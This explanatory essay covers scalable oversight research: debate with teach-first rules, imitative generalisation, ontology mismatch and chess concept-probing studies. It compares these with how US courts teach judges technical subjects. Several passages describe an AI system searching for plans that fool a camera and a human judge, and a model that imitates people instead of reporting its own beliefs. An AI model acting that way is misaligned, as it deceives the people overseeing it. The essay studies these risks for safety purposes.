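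They object that it may still take too much effort. The vault system acquired its knowledge by gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. Nobody has to understand these adjustments, whereas science changes people's beliefs through steps they understand. There is no particular reason to expect the two processes to produce the same knowledge with the same effort.

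Their example is protein folding. Training a model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does could well be much more expensive than training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold. In the extreme case, the best way to learn about biology would be to train large networks on biological data, and people would know nothing about those networks except that they predict well.

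The researchers want a method that needs only slightly more computation than building the system without safeguards. If training the vault system takes 100 units of computation and teaching people what it knows takes another 300, a cautious developer could do both, but a less cautious competitor could build the same system with a quarter of the computation. A government that required every developer to do the teaching would remove the competitor's advantage, but the teaching would still cause a delay.

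Christiano and colleagues say only that this premise is plausible. They accept that either process could be more efficient for any given piece of knowledge. They also say the objection would fail if someone could argue convincingly that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can, but they didn't see how to make that argument.

In an ordinary dispute, a judge may not need to learn everything the system knows. As Shah argued about the Fortnite debate, the judge only has to follow one path through the argument, so the debaters would only have to teach the concepts on that path. The vault is harder because the system searches for plans that look good to people. If people understand 95% of the ways to tamper with the camera, the search can still settle on one of the other 5%, and the judge will then need a concept that nobody has taught.

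Whether the teaching is practical also depends on how often the same concepts recur. Suppose a debate relies on 12 new concepts, and a judge needs an hour to learn each. If the judge decides 500 debates that use the same 12, the lessons add less than a minute and a half to each debate. If each of the 500 debates needs 12 different concepts, the lessons take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. A teach-first rule is therefore practical only if the concepts apply in many settings, as Hewitt and colleagues say successful words do. The next system may also have new concepts, and the judge would then have to start again.

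### Searching for knowledge that people can use

If gradient descent learns so efficiently, people could try to use it themselves. The second teaching strategy, imitative generalisation, searches directly for the knowledge that would most help people make good predictions.

Suppose you have a collection of photographs labelled by breed, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow, and you want to label a second collection in which some huskies are on grass. A network trained on the first collection might learn that a lot of white in the bottom half of the picture means a husky, a rule that fails for huskies on grass. People would find this rule silly even if they had never seen a husky, and would prefer one that described a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf.

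Imitative generalisation looks for a set of notes, z, that people could use to label the pictures. In a simple version, it picks the notes with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible people find the notes before they look at the labelled photographs. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person using the notes would assign to the correct label y for photograph x, and the sum is over all photographs in the first collection. Models trained to imitate people's ratings can do most of the scoring. People then use the winning notes to label a sample of the second collection, and a final model learns to imitate those labels. People therefore decide how a rule learned on snow applies to grass, instead of leaving that to the network.

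Searching for knowledge people can use doesn't guarantee that the knowledge will be right. Suppose people find the wolf rule 1,000 times more plausible than the snow rule. If the two work equally well on 100 labelled photographs, the wolf rule wins. But snow is easy to see and a breed is hard to describe, so people might give the correct label a probability of 97% when using the snow rule and only 90% when using the wolf rule. The snow rule then fits the photographs better by a factor of (0.97/0.90)¹⁰⁰, or about 1,800, which outweighs its implausibility.

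The best form for the notes is also unclear. Text is the easiest to read, but many people learn breeds better from pictures. A written account of everything a large network has learned could be so long that people could read only small parts of it, and they would struggle to judge how plausible the whole was.

Another option is a neural network with notes attached to its parts, such as a note that one neuron detects ears. Even a blind person could then label photographs by running the network and reading off what it had detected. With only written instructions, that person would have to work through each image pixel by pixel. But the notes could be wrong, and if the snow detector were marked as a husky detector, the labels for the first collection would be just as accurate. To catch the mistake, someone would have to notice that this "husky detector" responds without any signal from the parts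 that detect ears, tails and fur.

### When the best model has no diamond in it

For the vault, imitative generalisation would search for the change to people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions of the video. Christiano and colleagues represent this picture as a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. A person's net might include variables for where the diamond is and whether a robber is in the building. The hope is that the search would add facts about transistors and leave these variables in place.

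Their second objection is that the best net might have no variable for a diamond. They call this an ontology mismatch, because the system's concepts don't match human ones. People who adopted the new net could predict every pixel of the video and still not know whether the diamond was safe. The search might also keep the word "diamond" but change what it refers to, which could be worse because people might not notice.

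Some mismatches would be easy to bridge. If a system records what is at every point in space, you can find a diamond by checking each point, even though the system has no separate entry for it. It would be harder to bridge the gap with a system that might predict society's future from principles about the spread of ideas, without representing what any individual wants or believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy cases, in which the system's representation of the world contains nothing that people would recognise as a concept.

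A teach-first rule cannot resolve this kind of mismatch. It works only if the judge can add a new concept to what they already know, as a chess player can add the queen retreat to an existing understanding of attack and defence. A judge who had to replace their old concepts would lose the terms in which people asked the question.

Christiano and colleagues don't think this makes the problem hopeless, because once people have the net, they can examine how it makes its predictions. The researchers compare this to aliens handing us the code of a simulation that we live in. Discovering the code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. Working out which parts of it correspond to chairs and people might take only a few years, because the right match could be obvious once someone found it. If so, understanding a finished model would be much faster than discovering it, which is encouraging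 for teaching in general. But a few years is still too long for a judge to wait, and the researchers wanted an account of how people would know that a match was correct.

### How likely the worst case is

The 2021 report tests ideas through a game. One player, the builder, proposes a training method, and another, the breaker, describes a coherent but not necessarily likely situation in which it would fail. The objections to teaching are moves by the breaker, so they show only that teaching could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another.

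They think a deep mismatch in physics, such as a system that models only atoms where people see objects, is a useful example but unlikely to happen. They also find it plausible that AI systems will think mostly in familiar terms, but say nobody knows enough to be confident. Christiano gave about even odds that the reporter problem has a solution that works in every case.

Some evidence from chess suggests that a strong system can learn concepts people already have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the program's activations, although it was trained without human games. People and AlphaZero had developed much the same ideas independently, presumably because the ideas are useful.

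In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reach the gloomier conclusion that a different network's computation becomes alien as it gets closer to choosing a move. The network plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect from the network's activations whether a position involved any of six human concepts, such as a knight outpost (a square from which a knight is hard to drive away). In the early layers, the best probes were right about 80–85% of the time. By the fifteenth of eighteen layers, accuracy had typically dropped to 50–65%.

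Their results don't establish that much. A probe can fail because the concept is present in a form it can't detect, or because the last layers keep only the information used to pick a move. The most flexible of their three probes also did the worst, scoring 57–67% on standard positions, while the best scored 77–86%. With enough labelled positions, a more flexible probe should find at least as much as a simple one, so a shortage of them probably accounts for some of the low scores.

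Chess is also a favourable case for shared concepts because the network receives the board as a set of pieces on squares, so it starts with the same kings and pawns that people see. The vault system receives only video and would have to form the concept of a diamond by itself. A language model, by contrast, learns the word "diamond" from a vast amount of human writing. But a model that knows exactly how people use a word can also more easily predict what they would say, and Christiano and colleagues warn that it may be hard to tell whether such a model is using the word to report its own beliefs or to imitate ours.

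## Who checks the lesson: how courts teach judges technical subjects

A teach-first rule lets a debater choose some of the concepts the judge will use to assess its argument. Even if every sentence of the lesson is true, the lesson can divide the problem in a way that favours that debater.

Suppose two debaters disagree about an oil company's share of the carbon dioxide from a barrel of oil. The total is 500 kilograms, with 80 from extracting and refining the oil and 420 from customers burning it. Alice teaches the judge to assign emissions to whoever released them, which makes the company's share 16%, while Bob teaches the judge to assign them to whoever extracted the oil, which makes it 100%. Neither has said anything false, but a judge who hears only one lesson may not realise that there is another way to assign the emissions.

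Dishonest debaters framed problems this way in the 2019 physics debates. Barnes and colleagues noticed that debates went worse when the honest side could only attack a compelling dishonest case than when it presented its own, so they had both debaters present their cases simultaneously. A teach-first rule could likewise require both debaters to give lessons before either starts to argue. American courts already do something similar for judges who must rule on technology they have never studied.

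### Tutorials in patent cases

A US patent ends with a list of claims, which define what the inventor may stop others from making or using. In *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996), the Supreme Court decided that judges, not juries, should interpret the claims. Because few judges are engineers, many ask for a technology tutorial on or shortly before the day of the hearing about what the claims mean.

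Each side typically gets between half an hour and an hour for its tutorial, which a lawyer or an expert witness presents. Some judges accept a recorded video instead. Many judges forbid argument, so presenters may explain how the technology works but not how the judge should read a disputed term. Some also bar the parties from quoting the tutorial later in the case, so presenters can answer questions without worrying that their answers will be used against them.

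A presenter who is banned from arguing can still choose what to emphasise. *Phillips v. AWH* (2005) was about steel wall panels for buildings such as prisons, and depended partly on whether the "baffles" inside them could stand at right angles to the wall. The patent explained that slanted baffles could deflect bullets. A tutorial that mentioned only this purpose would be accurate, but it would suggest that baffles have to slant. Baffles also helped the wall bear weight, which a plate at right angles can do, and the appeals court ruled that the term covered such plates. A judge would need the other side's tutorial to learn about this second purpose.

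Patent law has two further protections against a slanted lesson. Courts read a claim's words as a person of ordinary skill in the field would have understood them when the inventor applied for the patent. Inventors may define a term in their own way, but only in the patent documents, which they write before they know what a later lawsuit will be about. This limits changes of meaning in much the same way as questioning a saved copy of a debater.

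### Judge Alsup's climate tutorial

In 2017 San Francisco and Oakland sued BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell for the cost of protecting the cities from rising seas. The federal judge, William Alsup, had held tutorials in technology cases and ordered one on climate science for 21 March 2018. This was two months before he heard arguments on whether to dismiss the suits. Each side had an hour to present the history of climate research and another to present the best current science.

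Alsup also sent the parties eight questions in advance. Among other things, he asked why carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation when oxygen and nitrogen don't, and whether human breathing contributes to the build-up of carbon dioxide. Because the judge chose the questions, neither side could just leave out a topic it found awkward.

The cities brought three scientists, Myles Allen, Gary Griggs and Donald Wuebbles. Chevron sent a lawyer, Theodore Boutrous. He accepted the finding of the UN's climate science body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, that people had caused most of the recent warming. The other four companies stayed silent. Alsup gave them two weeks to say whether they disagreed with anything Boutrous had said, so they couldn't disown it later.

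The tutorial left little dispute about the physics, but Boutrous still framed the problem in Chevron's favour. He pointed out that the panel attributed rising emissions to economic and population growth, not to oil extraction. His point was accurate, and like Alice, he sorted emissions by who uses the fuel.

Alsup dismissed the suits in June 2018. He accepted the science but thought Congress and the president should deal with the problem. He also asked in his ruling whether it was fair to blame the companies for supplying what everyone had demanded. He may not have got this idea from the tutorial, since the companies could make the same point in legal argument. In 2020 an appeals court set aside the dismissal because of a dispute over whether the case belonged in federal court.

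### Experts chosen by the court

A federal judge who doesn't trust either side's lesson can appoint an expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and both sides may question that expert. Judges rarely use this power. When Cecil and Willging surveyed federal trial judges for *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), only about one in five had ever appointed an expert. Those who had done so almost always reached a result consistent with the expert's advice, so any bias in the expert could easily decide the case.

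Neutral experts can also be hard to find. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to review the evidence in thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants. Two years later they reported finding no good evidence that the implants caused diseases of the immune system. The plaintiffs' lawyers objected that one of the four had financial ties to a defendant, but Pointer let the report stand.

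### A reference book for judges

Judges can also learn from material that wasn't written for their particular case. The main example is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency, has published since 1994. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine became joint publishers with the third edition. Dechert's *New Manual On Scientific Evidence Offers Updated Rule 702 Roadmap For Courts* (2026) says judges are likely to consult the fourth edition when deciding which expert testimony to admit. That edition came out on 31 December 2025 with the manual's first-ever chapter on climate science, by Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton of Columbia University.

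The chapter stayed in the Center's version for just over five weeks. On 29 January 2026 a group of 27 Republican state attorneys general demanded its withdrawal. The Center replied in one sentence on 6 February that it had omitted the chapter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026). The National Academies kept their copy online until August, when they removed it pending an independent review. By then President Trump had threatened their funding, according to Clark's *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (2026). The Academies said in a statement quoted by the science magazine Eos that they were assessing how they had produced the chapter, not whether climate science is valid.

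Much of the dispute is about one narrow topic, attribution. RealClimate's *The Climate Science reference they don’t want Judges to read* (2026), a post on a blog by climate scientists, says the attorneys general really objected to the discussion of attribution and to the idea that scientists can assign part of the damage from climate change to particular emitters. Critics agree that attribution matters most. A forensic accountant complains in National Law Review's *The Reference Manual Fails Its Own Test* (2026) that the chapter presents disputed probability models as settled methods and plays down their uncertainty. A judge could learn all the physics correctly and still get a slanted view of attribution, which decides who pays.

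The chapter's origins give some support to the complaint about bias. Pielke's *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies* quotes emails from a House Judiciary Committee staff report, which show that the National Academies first invited Michael Burger to write the chapter. Burger directs a climate law centre at Columbia and works with the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing oil companies. He disclosed this work, and in March 2023 the Center told him that he shouldn't be an author. The next day he assured Wentz and Horton that he would keep contributing "behind the scenes", and in April they had a draft with his edits.

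Roger Pielke Jr. of the American Enterprise Institute, a critic of the chapter, calls this ghost authorship. He calculates that over 40% of the text on attributing extreme weather came from a 2020 article led by Burger. Wentz had said that Burger wrote none of the chapter, and that the reused passages came from parts of the article that she and Horton had written. The emails show that Burger helped edit the draft, and letting an interested party do that was a serious failure. They don't show how much of his wording survived, or that any scientific statement in the chapter is false.

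Mogensen reports in *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge's manual* that, according to the chapter's authors, outside scientists and judges reviewed it, along with staff from both publishers. But one reviewer was a colleague at Burger's centre, and another was Wuebbles, who had presented for the cities in Alsup's courtroom. The Center's research director wanted a legal reviewer of similar standing from outside Burger's centre but told the authors that she hadn't found one. The people who know most about how climate science bears on lawsuits often work on those lawsuits.

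Removing the chapter wasn't neutral either. ProPublica notes that it left judges with no official guidance on climate evidence while two climate cases were before the Supreme Court. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Letter to Federal Judicial Center* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that in June another coalition of 23 attorneys general, joined by New York, Chicago and Harris County in Texas, wrote to oppose the decision. Without a lesson on attribution, judges have to learn about it from the parties. If a teach-first rule let one debater veto the other's lesson, that debater could use the veto to control the framework.

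### Whether lessons help jurors

Even a fair lesson has to help people tell good evidence from bad, which starts with understanding the evidence. Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2011), in *Science in the Jury Box*, showed 480 people from a jury pool a videotaped mock trial with expert testimony about mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers. Most understood the evidence fairly well, though some drew mistaken conclusions from it.

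In *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) tested whether instruction improves judgement. New Jersey had written new instructions to teach jurors about the weaknesses of human memory and the ways police can influence a witness at a line-up. The researchers showed 335 mock jurors a 35-minute murder trial. The eyewitness identification was strong for some jurors and weak for others, and each juror heard either the new or the standard instructions.

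The odds of a conviction were 2.55 times as high with the standard instructions as with the New Jersey lesson (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 4.89). If 20% of jurors would convict after the New Jersey lesson, about 39% would convict after the standard instructions. But the lesson reduced trust in strong and weak identifications equally, so jurors didn't get better at telling them apart.

An opposing expert may have the same effect. Levett and Kovera tested this in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008). Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either good or flawed research. Some transcripts added a prosecution expert, who in one version criticised the research methods directly. Jurors who read the prosecution expert's testimony convicted more often, whether or not the defence expert's research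 was flawed. This is discouraging for debate because the prosecution expert's job was much like Bob's.

Some lessons do work better. In *The Eyewitness, the Expert Psychologist, and the Jury* (1989), Cutler, Penrod and Dexter found that students who heard an expert explain eyewitness memory paid more attention to how well the witness had been able to see and remember the culprit. All these experiments used mock trials, and the two on eyewitnesses covered a subject jurors already had opinions about, but they still suggest how to test a lesson under a teach-first rule. The test should include good and bad arguments that use the new concept, and the judge should have to accept the good ones. A vocabulary quiz would not be enough, and neither would counting the false arguments the judge rejects, because a judge who rejects everything would get full marks.

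### Concepts that nobody else can vouch for

Developers could copy much of what courts do. They could have both debaters teach before either argues, ban argument during the lessons and let the judge set questions in advance. These rules would make it harder for one debater to choose the whole framework.

But courts teach judges concepts that other people already understand. If Alsup had doubted both sides' account of infrared absorption, he could have asked another physicist or opened a textbook. When the climate chapter appeared, outsiders knew enough to criticize it. Patent courts can ask what a skilled person in the field would take a word to mean. If an AI system has a concept that is new to everyone, nobody outside the debate can say what the lesson left out.

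The opposing debater is then the only critic available. Bob has a reason to expose a slanted lesson if it hurts his chances, but he can do so only if he sees another way to divide the problem. If he is a copy of Alice, he may have the same blind spots. A system from another developer would be a more independent critic, but it would also need to have learned the concept, and it might have trained on much of the same data.

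The judge could also test the new concept by using it to predict outcomes that neither debater controls. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero didn't need a neutral expert to vouch for its lessons, because chess games have clear results. Such a test can show that a concept is useful, but it may not reveal a slanted framework. Alice's and Bob's ways of sorting the emissions from a barrel of oil both give the correct total of 500 kilograms, so the judge couldn't choose between them by measuring the total.
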